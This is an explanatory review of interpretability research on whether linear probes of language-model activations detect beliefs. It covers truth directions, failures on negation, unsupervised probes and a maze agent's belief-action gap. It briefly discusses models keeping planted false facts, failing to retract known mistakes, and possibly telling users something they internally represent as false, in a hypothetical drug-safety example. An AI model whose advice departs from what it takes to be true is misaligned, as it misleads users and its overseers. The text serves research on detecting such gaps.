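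They depart further from interpretationism by saying that attributing beliefs to language models would be unhelpful, or at least much less helpful, if no internal state met the standards. That claim depended partly on how little behavior there was to go on in 2024. Smolin and Wilder have since used attributed beliefs to predict capable models' decisions without looking inside the models. If a model's decisions were that predictable and nobody could find a uniform truth state in it, it would be better to conclude that the model has beliefs in a form that current probes can't read.

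### Harding's three conditions

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding asks the more basic question of when activations represent anything at all. She imagines a model that has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical but wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suggests that the model took "waltzes" for a verb. To test this, we need to know what it would mean for the model to represent a word as a verb, and to do so by mistake.

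Harding's conditions are information, use and misrepresentation. The activations must carry information about a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and the model must use that information to perform its task. The activations must also be able to misrepresent the property. If they represent the noun "waltzes" as a verb, for example, the later layers will typically process it as a verb. Harding includes this condition because researchers want to explain a model's failures as well as its successes. She offers the three conditions as building blocks for different theories of representation, and doesn't claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

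Herrmann and Levinstein match Harding's information condition to their accuracy standard and her use condition to their use standard. Their other two standards, coherence and uniformity, have no counterpart in her account, because a property like being a noun doesn't have to fit together with other claims about the world. They consider her misrepresentation condition redundant, since anything that can mark claims as true can mark false ones as true. *Representation in large language models* (2025) has information and use conditions much like Harding's, but it also leaves out misrepresentation as a test of whether something is a representation.

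Misrepresentation deserves more attention, though, from anyone trying to find out what a model believes. Suppose the assistant model learned its pharmacology from an old manual, and a probe reads "true" for the false claim that two drugs are safe together. The accuracy standard counts this as the probe's error, but the probe may have correctly detected a false belief. Harding's idea suggests a way to tell whether the model or the probe is mistaken. If the model is mistaken, later layers should process the claim as they process other claims the model accepts, and changing the state to "false" should make the model start warning people. If the probe is mistaken, changing the state should have no such effect. Researchers who want to detect false beliefs need this test more than another set of settled facts.

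### A test of all four standards

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four standards. They used linear probes to look for a direction, much like the one in the graph-paper example, in the residual stream and in individual attention heads. The residual stream is the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Attention heads are separate units within a layer that move information between tokens.

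Large models did well on accuracy, and steering their activations along the probe's direction reliably changed what they did. Coherence, however, was only moderate across models. Mendozza and Søgaard measured it with calibrated probes and by testing probes on datasets they were not trained on. Uniformity depended on the training data, and diverse data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the findings support attributing beliefs to these models on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalist views hold that a state is a belief because of the role it plays.

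This is stronger evidence than a good score on any one standard. For example, a state that only detected whether claims were easy to check would be less likely to also pass tests of coherence and use. The moderate coherence is harder to evaluate without a minimum to compare it with. It might mean that the models' beliefs are only moderately coherent, or that the probes imperfectly measure more coherent beliefs.

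Even if a probe needs diverse training data to find a direction that works across subjects, the model may have had that direction all along, since a probe trained only on cities could easily learn something peculiar to cities. But the point of uniformity is to let researchers read beliefs on subjects they couldn't include in the training data, so the most informative test is how well the direction works on a subject unlike any used to find it.

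### Belief or acceptance

Friedman and Duede argue that a state could meet all four standards and still not be a belief. They use the philosopher Michael Bratman's distinction between believing something and accepting it, which means treating it as settled enough to act on. During a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, plan her questions around his innocence and keep her arguments consistent with it, even though she believes he probably did it.

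Most of what people accept is true, so a probe that detected acceptance could be accurate. Acceptances have to be fairly coherent to be useful in planning, they occur on every topic, and they guide action. Steering a model along the direction found by such a probe would change its behavior just as steering its beliefs would. If the "false" state in the drug example is an acceptance, the model may be treating the drugs as dangerous only to be on the safe side.

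Friedman and Duede propose telling the two apart by varying the context, the evidence and the practical stakes. Beliefs should change with the evidence and otherwise stay the same across contexts, while acceptances can change when only the stakes do. Researchers could give the assistant model the same facts about two drugs in a pub quiz and in a hospital, then add a new clinical trial in both settings. The hospital prompt could not include extra medical information, such as the patient's age, because that would change the evidence too.

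Friedman and Duede think current probes are too coarse for this, and that designing the right dataset would be a research project in itself. But behavior has a problem of its own here. Suppose the model is 90% confident that the drugs are safe together, and that a safe combination is worth 1 point. If an interaction would cost 5 points, recommending the drugs has an expected value of

0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4,

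so the model should recommend them. If an interaction would cost 50 points, the expected value is −4.1 and it shouldn't. Its advice changes with the stakes although its belief doesn't, just as it would if the model had merely accepted that the drugs were safe. A probe could separate these cases if its reading stayed at 0.9 in one and fell in the other. Asking the model for a probability might work too, provided that it answers honestly. So the best test takes its design from behavioral research and includes internal readings among its results.

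An Anthropic experiment is a partial model for such a test. Researchers gave models false facts either in the prompt or through further training on artificial documents. Under pressure, the prompted models abandoned the facts, which is what we would expect if they had only accepted them for the conversation. The models with further training kept them even when challenged directly or made to reason at length. One Qwen model still gave 450°F as the normal temperature for baking cakes after generating nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning. This looks much more like belief, but believers should also respond to evidence, so a model that kept giving 450°F after seeing good evidence for 350°F would fail the other half of the test.

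A simple probe may also be unable to distinguish belief from acceptance. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* examines how three models track what is really the case and what someone in a story believes. The models seem to store both in the same kind of internal slot and use a separate mechanism to select the one a question is about. Swapping the slot's contents between the two moved the model's answer 87% to 95% of the way toward the swapped value. Someone who decoded "blue" from the slot would not know whether the model took the object to be blue or took a character to believe it was. Acceptance may work differently from tracking other people's beliefs. But if it also shares a slot with belief, researchers will have to find the mechanism that selects between them.

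### Beliefs that come in fragments

Some philosophers deny that a person's beliefs form one unified set. Friedman and Duede take from Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo the view that different contexts can bring out different beliefs. For example, a fast typist may be unable to say which letter is to the left of J, even though she types it without hesitation. If a model's beliefs are like this, a single probe reading may miss some of them. The model could also have beliefs but fail tests of coherence and uniformity because those beliefs are fragmented.

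*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) may report an example. Models seldom retracted their wrong answers, even when they had the knowledge to recognize the mistake. Probes showed that they tended to represent the answers they didn't retract as correct, including some that were false, and steering this state changed whether they retracted. There is therefore a good case that this state meets the use standard. But it seems to conflict with something else the model knows, as if giving an answer had brought out one fragment and suppressed another.

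To test for fragmentation, researchers would have to take readings in many contexts and look for a pattern. Suppose again that, across many conversations, the assistant model represents the two drugs as dangerous when a pharmacist asks and as safe when it writes a patient's schedule. Suppose also that in each setting, the readings about doses and side effects agree with the reading about safety, and steering them changes what the model does there. This would be good evidence of two fragments, each of which could meet the standards in its own setting. If the readings varied just as much between prompts of the same kind, the model would have no settled belief about whether the drugs are safe.

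We can make any set of readings coherent by dividing it into enough fragments, so researchers should fix the boundaries between contexts in advance and check that they predict the readings on new prompts. They would also have to rule out acceptance, which varies with context too. The lawyer can say what she thinks mid-trial if a colleague asks her privately, while the typist can't name the letter until she pretends to type. To test for acceptance, researchers could interrupt the model as it writes the schedule, ask it to set the task aside, and see whether the reading for "these drugs are safe together" changes at once.

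## Whether a truth probe reads belief or something that goes with truth

A probe's accuracy alone can't show that it detects what a model takes to be true. How far we can trust its reading for "these drugs are safe together" therefore depends on how researchers found the probe's direction and which statements they tested it on.

### How researchers find a truth direction

Many researchers use statements labeled true or false to train a logistic probe, which in the version that Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* computes

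P(true) = σ(w · (h − m)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here h is the list of activations at a statement's last token, and m is the average of h over the training statements. The probe multiplies each number in h − m by the matching weight in w and adds up the results, and σ turns the total into a probability. Training adjusts w to make the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible, and the resulting w is the truth direction.

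Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a method that needs no such training. They average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Suppose again that each statement has only two activations, with these made-up values:

| Statement | First number | Second number | Score | P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 5 | 3 | 7 | 0.999 |
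| Paris is in Italy | 3 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Aspirin is a drug | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Aspirin is a metal | 0 | 1 | −7 | 0.001 |

The true statements average (3.5, 3) and the false ones (1.5, 1), so θ is (2, 2). The average of all four is (2.5, 2). The score for "Aspirin is a drug" is 2 × (2 − 2.5) + 2 × (3 − 2) = 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies all four statements correctly.

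A logistic probe trained for long enough on these points would also classify them correctly, but its direction would be straight up, because the gap between true and false statements is widest in that direction. The difference matters for interventions. If we add (2, 2) to "Paris is in Italy", it lands on (5, 3), where the model represents a true statement about Paris. If we move it straight up by 2, it lands on (3, 3), which is on the true side of the logistic probe's line but is not where the model represents any statement about Paris. Marks and Tegmark therefore expected their method to find better directions for interventions, even when a logistic probe classifies statements equally well.

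Both methods need labels, which are no help on questions that people can't answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into a pair of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two must be right, so the probabilities a probe gives them, p⁺ and p⁻, should add up to 1. For each pair, training tries to minimize

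[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Without the second term, a probe that always output 0.5 would be perfectly consistent and have zero loss. With it, that probe's loss is 0.25 per pair. The term also pushes the probabilities toward 0 and 1. Changing 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 lowers the loss from 0.16 to 0.0001 however unsure the model is, so we can't treat the probabilities as the model's degrees of belief.

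The probe's loss is zero whether it assigns 1 and 0 to a pair of opposite answers or 0 and 1, so the method separates answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues score the probe with each group treated as the true one and keep the higher accuracy, which therefore can't fall below 50%.

### High accuracy, until someone added "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, compiled 6,084 true and false sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained a small neural network on a language model's activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed by memorizing facts about that topic. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for Meta's OPT-6.7b and 83% for its LLaMA-2-7b. When they showed OPT a few labeled examples and asked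 it directly whether sentences were true, it scored about 54%.

The probe was doing more than detecting likely text. OPT gave "Humans don't need water" about 400,000 times the probability of "H2O is water, which is essential for humans", but the probe scored the first sentence 0.03 for truth and the second 0.90. It was less accurate on 245 sentences that OPT had written, at 56% to 64% depending on the layer.

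In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b and got similar results. They then noticed that the sentences contained almost no negations, so they wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges below cover the three late layers they tried.

| Sentences tested | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81–83% | 72–77% |
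| Negated, with no negated sentences in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, after training on the original sentences and on negations from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

Herrmann and Levinstein later summarized the results for facts as a fall in accuracy from over 80% to 40–60%. A score of 37% is more informative than one of 50%, because guessing at random would give about 50%. If the probe detected only whether the things in a sentence go together, as the earth and orbiting the sun do, and ignored the word "not", it would label each negated sentence the same way as the original. A probe that was 82% accurate on the originals would then score about 18% on the negated sentences. The real scores lie between 18% and 82%, so the probe may be detecting a mixture of truth and association.

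Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that an accurate probe might not measure the model's beliefs. Suppose your uncle is always wrong about the stock market. You can make accurate forecasts by reversing what he says, but your forecasts aren't his beliefs, and he doesn't use them when he buys stocks. Likewise, training penalizes the probe for wrong answers, but it doesn't ensure that the model uses the information as the probe does.

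### Consistency without labels

Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on six models that predate ChatGPT, using ten sets of questions, including whether film reviews were positive. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the questions. For the other five, the method was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a logistic probe trained with labels.

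Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. They found that correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so UnifiedQA may have done worse only because the prompt was unusual, not because it gave answers it knew were wrong.

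When Levinstein and Herrmann tried Burns and colleagues' method on LLaMA 30b, the probes were almost perfectly consistent but only 50% to 57% accurate. At the last layer, the average probability was 0.97 for sentences without "not" and 0.035 for sentences with it. The probe had detected the presence of "not", which differs within every pair just as truth does. The method subtracts the average activations for each half of the pairs to prevent this, but that didn't work here.

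Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is general. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. The loss is then zero on every question. The proof doesn't show that training will find such probes, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, and on two versions of Google's T5.

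In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film review prompts. On Chinchilla, the methods without labels often sorted the prompts by the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. In another experiment, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was positive. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler version, Alice classified texts correctly except when they were about companies, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes gave the answers Alice would have given about companies. They differed from the rest only in their random starting values.

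Logistic probes trained with labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the information about the reviews.

Stricter consistency tests might also help. Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that a consistent probe might detect "true and commonly believed" instead of "true". A test could reveal this by using an obscure fact. Few people have heard of Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, so neither "Tiztoutine is in Morocco" nor its negation is both true and commonly believed. The probe would give both a low probability, and the two probabilities would not add up to 1. But as with the Sherlock Holmes stories, no consistency test would reveal that a probe had found the opinions of a character whose views are all consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to represent many such sets of opinions, since knowing what different groups and famous people believe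 helps to predict what they write.

### A second direction for negated sentences

Marks and Tegmark used simpler statements than Azaria and Mitchell and included negations from the start. They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. The two sets have little in common except that each includes both true and false statements. In the smallest model, probes carried over less well to new subjects.

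They also checked that the direction they had found did not merely track likely text. For statements such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' means 'giraffe'", truth has a correlation of 0.95 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter model assigns to the text. For negated versions, the correlation is −0.89. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns a higher probability to "France" than to any other country, even though "France" makes the statement false. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the datasets where likelihood and truth differ.

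Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained the trouble with negation by proposing two directions instead of one, as Poulis and colleagues describe. A general direction separates true from false in every sentence. A polarity direction does so in affirmative sentences and does the reverse in negated ones. Suppose a statement's position along the first is a or −a, and along the second b or −b:

| Statement | General | Polarity |
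|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | a | b |
| False, affirmative | −a | −b |
| True, negated | a | −b |
| False, negated | −a | b |

If we train only on affirmative statements, the difference in means is (2a, 2b), and a true negated statement scores 2a² − 2b². If b is larger than a, this score is negative and the probe classifies negated statements backward. If a and b are equal, the score is zero and the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If we train on all four kinds of statement, the polarity numbers cancel in the averages, so the difference in means becomes (2a, 0) and the probe classifies every statement correctly.

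Poulis and colleagues found each of these situations at different depths of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, polarity explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. Probes trained on affirmative sentences about cities misclassified almost all the negated ones in layers 4 to 10, but classified them correctly in later layers. Bürger and colleagues had analyzed layer 12, so their two directions may describe one stage in the model's processing.

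This doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, because their probes failed in the last few layers of LLaMA 30b, where the general direction should have been dominant. Their messier training sentences could be part of the reason, as could their use of multilayer neural networks as probes instead of a single direction.

### Harder statements and other contexts

Poulis and colleagues tested two Llama and two Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on statements that take different amounts of work to check. They measured how often a probe scored a true statement higher than a false one, so guessing would give 0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, the model they report in detail, a probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" did well on negations and on two such statements joined by "and", but badly on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: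 Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund."

A probe trained on an easier counting task, with lists of two cities, scored only 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but the first probe's direction captured little of it. Similarly, a probe trained on sums such as 37 + 15 = 52 scored 0.96 on simple statements about cities but did poorly on calculations with two or three steps.

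This pattern is worrying for the drug example because working out whether two drugs interact may take several steps, such as recalling that one drug slows the breakdown of the second and that too much of the second causes bleeding. A probe trained on capital cities could easily miss what the model has worked out about the drugs.

The truth direction also depends on the prompt. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction was almost perpendicular to the one they found without the question. The model may judge a statement properly only when asked about it. Or the probe may detect the answer the model is about to give, since the last token of these prompts comes just before the reply. That would make little difference if the model is truthful, but such a probe would be useless for catching a lie.

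According to Poulis and colleagues, Schouten and colleagues (2025) found that truth directions are sensitive to context. A premise placed before a statement can change the probe's reading. This may be appropriate, because beliefs should change with the evidence. If the prompt first describes a new trial in which two drugs caused bleeding, the reading for "these drugs are safe together" should fall. But it might also fall if the prompt says the trial took place in a novel, in which case the probe would be tracking what is true in the story. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could give the model the same premise from a reliable source, from an unreliable source and as fiction.

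Poulis and colleagues also review other recent findings, which are similarly mixed. Bao and colleagues (2025) found that probes generalized well to logical variations of their training statements but less well to difficult question sets. Haller and colleagues (2025) found that probes became less reliable when the statements were reworded. Ying and colleagues (2026) argue that some truth directions in models are more general than others, and that generalization across factual, logical and fictional truth is limited. Liu and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported that probes trained on one task failed on others, but did better when trained on more than 40 datasets.

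Researchers still look for representations of truth without using labels. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) takes pairs of nearly identical statements, one true and one false, and finds the main direction in which their activations differ. It covers 14 small models from six families, a much wider range than most studies. But anything else that regularly differs within the pairs could contribute to the direction, as the word "not" did in LLaMA 30b.

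The effect of model size is harder to judge. Marks and Tegmark's larger models had more general truth directions than their smallest one, which gives some reason to expect still better results from today's models. But the largest models in these experiments, Chinchilla and LLaMA-2-70B, are years old.

### What the labels leave open

Other properties besides being easy to check also go with truth on settled questions. Levinstein and Herrmann list some that would have served almost as well as truth on the datasets they used, including "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". They compare this to training a program to tell cows from camels using only photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which may teach it to recognize grass instead of cows.

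In a real model, many different properties could fit a probe's training labels. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations at each layer, and Poulis and colleagues trained some of their probes on 1,116 statements. When activations outnumber statements, some direction almost always fits the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing the probe on new statements rules out these accidental fits, but it doesn't rule out a property that coincides with truth in both the training statements and the new ones.

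| Statement | True | Widely believed | Familiar pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paris is in Italy | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | No | No | Yes |
| Tiztoutine is in Morocco | Yes | No | No |
| People use only a tenth of their brains | No | Yes | Yes |

If every true statement in a dataset is widely believed and every false one is widely disbelieved, the labels can't show whether a probe has learned to predict truth or popular belief. Adding a few obscure truths and popular myths isn't enough if researchers then report only overall accuracy. If these make up 2% of the statements, a probe that perfectly detected what people widely believe would still score 98%, so researchers need to report its accuracy on that 2% separately.

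An interpreter of speech has the same problem. If the German speaker has accepted "Es regnet" only when it was raining and the streets were wet, the sentence could mean either that it is raining or that the streets are wet. Charity doesn't help the interpreter choose, because the speaker is right on both readings. The interpreter needs a case where only one reading is true, such as when someone washes the street on a sunny day. Similarly, when truth and common belief coincide, a probe's accuracy doesn't help a researcher tell which one it tracks.

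The researcher is at a disadvantage because the interpreter can see that the street is wet and the sky is clear. To separate truth from expert opinion in the same way, the researcher would need statements that experts get wrong, and both the researcher and the model would have to know that the experts are wrong. But researchers take most of their labels from experts. When the experts are wrong, those labels are wrong too, and a probe for expert opinion will score higher than a probe for truth.

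We also have reason to expect language models to represent something close to truth but not identical to it. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a tiny one-layer transformer on text in which true statements appeared near other true statements and false ones near false ones. The model first memorized individual facts. Much later it learned to separate true from false along a direction, which helped it predict the text that followed. Real text has some of this structure, since a careful encyclopedia article contains many truths and a conspiracy website contains many falsehoods. But knowing whether the writer is reliable is what helps a model predict such text. A model could therefore represent "this is what a careful writer would say", and it would be very hard to distinguish that from "this is true" with a probe.

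### How far the alternatives can be narrowed

The results on negation show that better training data can rule out a specific rival explanation of what a probe reads. In the two-direction example, polarity disappeared from the difference in means once the training data included equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. The same method works for any property that researchers can balance between true and false statements, such as familiarity or sentence length. But researchers have to think of the property first, and nobody had balanced for negation until Levinstein and Herrmann pointed out the problem.

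Calculations are especially useful because researchers can label them without relying on anyone's opinion. Probably nobody has ever believed, or written in a textbook, that (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, but anyone can check it. A probe that was trained on statements about cities and classified such calculations correctly probably wouldn't be detecting common belief. Poulis and colleagues' probes did worst on these calculations. Their probes did generalize from single sums to cities, which is some evidence that they weren't detecting common belief, but it is weaker because sums like 37 + 15 = 52 do appear in print.

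Using several probes helps less than one might expect. Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search mostly agreed with a standard statistical method that doesn't use consistency, and both could be wrong about the same prompts. Agreement is stronger evidence when the probes were trained on data with different flaws. If one probe was trained on number comparisons and another on Spanish vocabulary, and both classify the claim about the drugs as false, it is harder to find a single misleading property that would explain both results.

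Interventions can rule out properties that the model represents but doesn't use. Marks and Tegmark had LLaMA-2 label statements about Spanish words as true or false, and shifted its activations along directions they had found with other statements. On their scale, 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements "true" as confidently as it normally labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they used statements about cities and their negations to find the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, and shifting along that direction scored 0.85. A logistic regression probe trained on the same data was about equally accurate, but its direction scored only 0.33. We would expect this if logistic probes often find a direction that sorts statements well but isn't the one the model uses.

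However, the direction for likely text scored 0.70, even though probes based on it were poor at classifying statements as true or false. In the reverse test, which aimed to make the model label true statements false, it scored 0.54, against 0.97 for the direction from cities. Marks and Tegmark think the direction for likely text may have had an effect because truth and likelihood are closely correlated for Spanish vocabulary. So a direction can change whether a model labels a statement true without being a direction for truth.

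Combining these methods would leave few plausible alternatives to the view that the probe reads belief. A direction that separates true from false statements across negations, myths, obscure facts and long calculations, and that changes the model's answers on all of them, doesn't represent common belief or familiar phrases. It could still represent what a well-informed person would say, or what a character believes, if the model is writing as someone who is right about everything the researchers tested.

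On Fodor's theory, a concept that both zebras and painted mules trigger is about zebras if the mules trigger it only because zebras do. A language model learned most of its pharmacology from what people wrote, so its internal state responds to the facts about drugs only because informed people wrote them down. By Fodor's test, the state might therefore represent informed opinion instead of truth. But most of us also learned what we know about medicine from other people, and we don't conclude that our beliefs are about what doctors say. If the model also corrects its sources when a calculation or new evidence shows that they are wrong, we have much less reason to treat its case differently.

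How much this matters depends on whether pharmacologists have studied the drug combination. If they have found it dangerous, a reading of "false" is alarming whether it reflects the model's own judgment or its representation of medical opinion, because the model has told the user that the drugs are safe. If nobody has studied the combination, the model may have worked out a danger that no expert knows about. A probe for informed opinion could miss that danger, and researchers would have no label that would reveal the mistake.

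## Whether the information found inside guides what the model does

A probe that classifies "these drugs are safe together" as false may have detected information that has no effect on the model's advice. Similarly, a patient's file may record an allergy on a page the doctor never opens. Anyone who reads the whole file can learn about the allergy, but it didn't influence what the doctor prescribed.

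This can easily happen in a transformer, because a layer may respond to some patterns in the activations and ignore others. In the original graph-paper example, the two numbers added up to 8 for true statements and 4 for false ones. Suppose the next layer uses only the difference between the numbers. The difference is 2 for both statements about Paris and −4 for both statements about aspirin, so the layer's output can depend on the topic but not on whether the statement is true. A probe that adds the numbers would still correctly classify all four statements as true or false.

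The distinction between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses matters on all three views of belief. For an interpretationist who relies on behavior, a state that never affects what the model does can't help predict its behavior. For a representationalist, such a state doesn't play the role of a belief. Lewis's interpreter could still count a state as a belief if it has no effect in one conversation, but only if it has its usual effects in most others.

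### A model in a maze

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely an agent's actions follow its beliefs. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model with public weights, find its way through a maze drawn in text on a 9-by-9 grid. The model had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid, including its own position, then reasoned in writing and moved left, right, up or down. It made 3,194 decisions in 200 runs.

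Probes on the model's activations gave probabilities for where it was, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Okcu and colleagues treated these probabilities as the model's beliefs. They estimated its preferences with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the values that best explain an agent's choices. They could then calculate how much value each move lost.

Suppose the probes imply an 80% chance that the agent is in square X and a 20% chance that it is in square Y. Suppose also that the squares it could move to have these made-up values:

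| Move | Value from X | Value from Y | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 5 | 1 | 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 |
| Right | 2 | 6 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 |

The agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.8 given its beliefs. Moving up would have had an expected value of 4.2, so the belief-action gap is 4.2 − 2.8 = 1.4. If the agent had known exactly where it was, it could have moved up from X and right from Y, for an expected value of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2. The extra 5.2 − 4.2 = 1.0 is the value of better information. The agent's choice isn't at fault for missing this 1.0, because no single move could have achieved an expected value of 5.2.

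In general, if V(s, a) is the value of the state that move a leads to from state s, and E is the average over the states the agent might be in, then

expected regret = [maxₐ E V(s, a) − E V(s, chosen move)] + [E maxₐ V(s, a) − maxₐ E V(s, a)].

The left-hand bracket is the belief-action gap and the right-hand bracket is the value of better information. In the example, they add up to 2.4. Okcu and colleagues calculated both for moves they forced the model to make immediately and for moves it made after reasoning:

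| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of better information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Uncertainty of the decoded beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves matched the decoded beliefs more closely, even though those beliefs had become less certain. The gap between moves and beliefs also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning, so probe errors aren't the only cause of the gap.

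Reasoning may have made the model better at acting on what it knew without making it less sure of its position. The extra uncertainty may come from the probes. Their accuracy at naming the exact square fell from 34.8% to 13.1% on states they hadn't trained on, but the model could still consult the grid in its prompt. When Okcu and colleagues asked the model which neighboring squares were blocked in 15 of the states, it was right every time. The probes after reasoning used only the last three tokens before the move. The model had usually settled on a move long before then, so it may not have needed to encode its position in those tokens.

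The estimated preferences are a bigger problem. They predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after, while random guessing among four moves would get 25%. If we are wrong about what the model wants, a sensible move can look like a failure to act on its beliefs. Okcu and colleagues also estimated the preferences separately before and after reasoning, so part of the fall in the gap may come from the change in those estimates.

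Some of Okcu and colleagues' other evidence doesn't depend on inferred preferences. In three cases, the model walked into a wall although it correctly reported that the way was blocked. These cases are striking, but there are only three, and asking the question may have brought out information that the model didn't use when it moved. Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. In the decisions where they also asked about its surroundings, its preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of these cases. This is less surprising than it sounds, because the questions were about adjacent walls, the key and the door, and a person can change their mind about the best route without learning anything new about where they are.

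Okcu and colleagues then tried to change the model's moves. When they added a sentence to its reasoning saying that its second choice was correct, it switched in every case where it had been less than 70% confident of its eventual move, and in 62.5% of cases where it had been at least 95% confident. Editing activations had much less effect. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than adding a random direction. Replacing all of a layer's activations for up to 12 tokens with those from another decision produced that decision's move 20.8% of the time.

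These edits don't show that the model ignores its position. Okcu and colleagues chose the place to edit because they could decode the model's decisiveness there, not because they could decode its belief about its position. They also had no edit already known to work on this model, so the failures may be due more to the edits than to the activations.

### Hidden facts in games

The maze agent's prompt contained everything it needed to know about the maze, but in many games players have to infer something they can't see. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three such games in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, testing Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. In the simplest, the model repeatedly chose A or B against an opponent that chose A with a fixed but hidden probability. The second was a form of poker with hidden cards. In the third, The Chameleon, all players but one know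 a secret word, and everyone gives a one-word clue. The players who know the word try to identify the one who doesn't, while that player tries to guess the word.

Sobotka and colleagues decoded five hidden facts from models' activations and also asked the models about them. Linear probes were more accurate than the models' own answers on four: the opponent's probabilities, an opponent's card, the identity of the chameleon and the game's Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone). The models' answers were more accurate only on the secret word. Sobotka and colleagues decoded that word by measuring how closely the activations matched the model's own representation of each candidate word, without training a probe, so the exception may just reflect a weaker method.

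To check whether the probes were doing the inference themselves, Sobotka and colleagues trained a similar linear predictor on the payoffs and past moves instead of on activations. It was almost as good as the probes at estimating the opponent's probabilities, which requires little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at predicting the equilibrium, so the model must have done some of the computation needed for that. Still, the probes had learned from thousands of labeled games, while the models answered without that practice. A probe that is more accurate than a model's answers therefore doesn't show that the model said something it didn't believe.

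Sobotka and colleagues next asked whether the models acted on the decoded information. In the repeated game, always choosing the best action given the decoded probabilities would have earned more than the model did in about 95% of games. For Llama, this strategy would have achieved 96.2% of the possible improvement from random choice to perfect play, while its actual play achieved only 34.4%.

The 95% figure is less bad than it sounds because Sobotka and colleagues compared expected payoffs. A model that gave the best action a probability of 99% would still count as doing worse than a player who always chose it. The 34.4% figure is more informative, and they reached the same conclusion when they assumed the model always took its most likely action.

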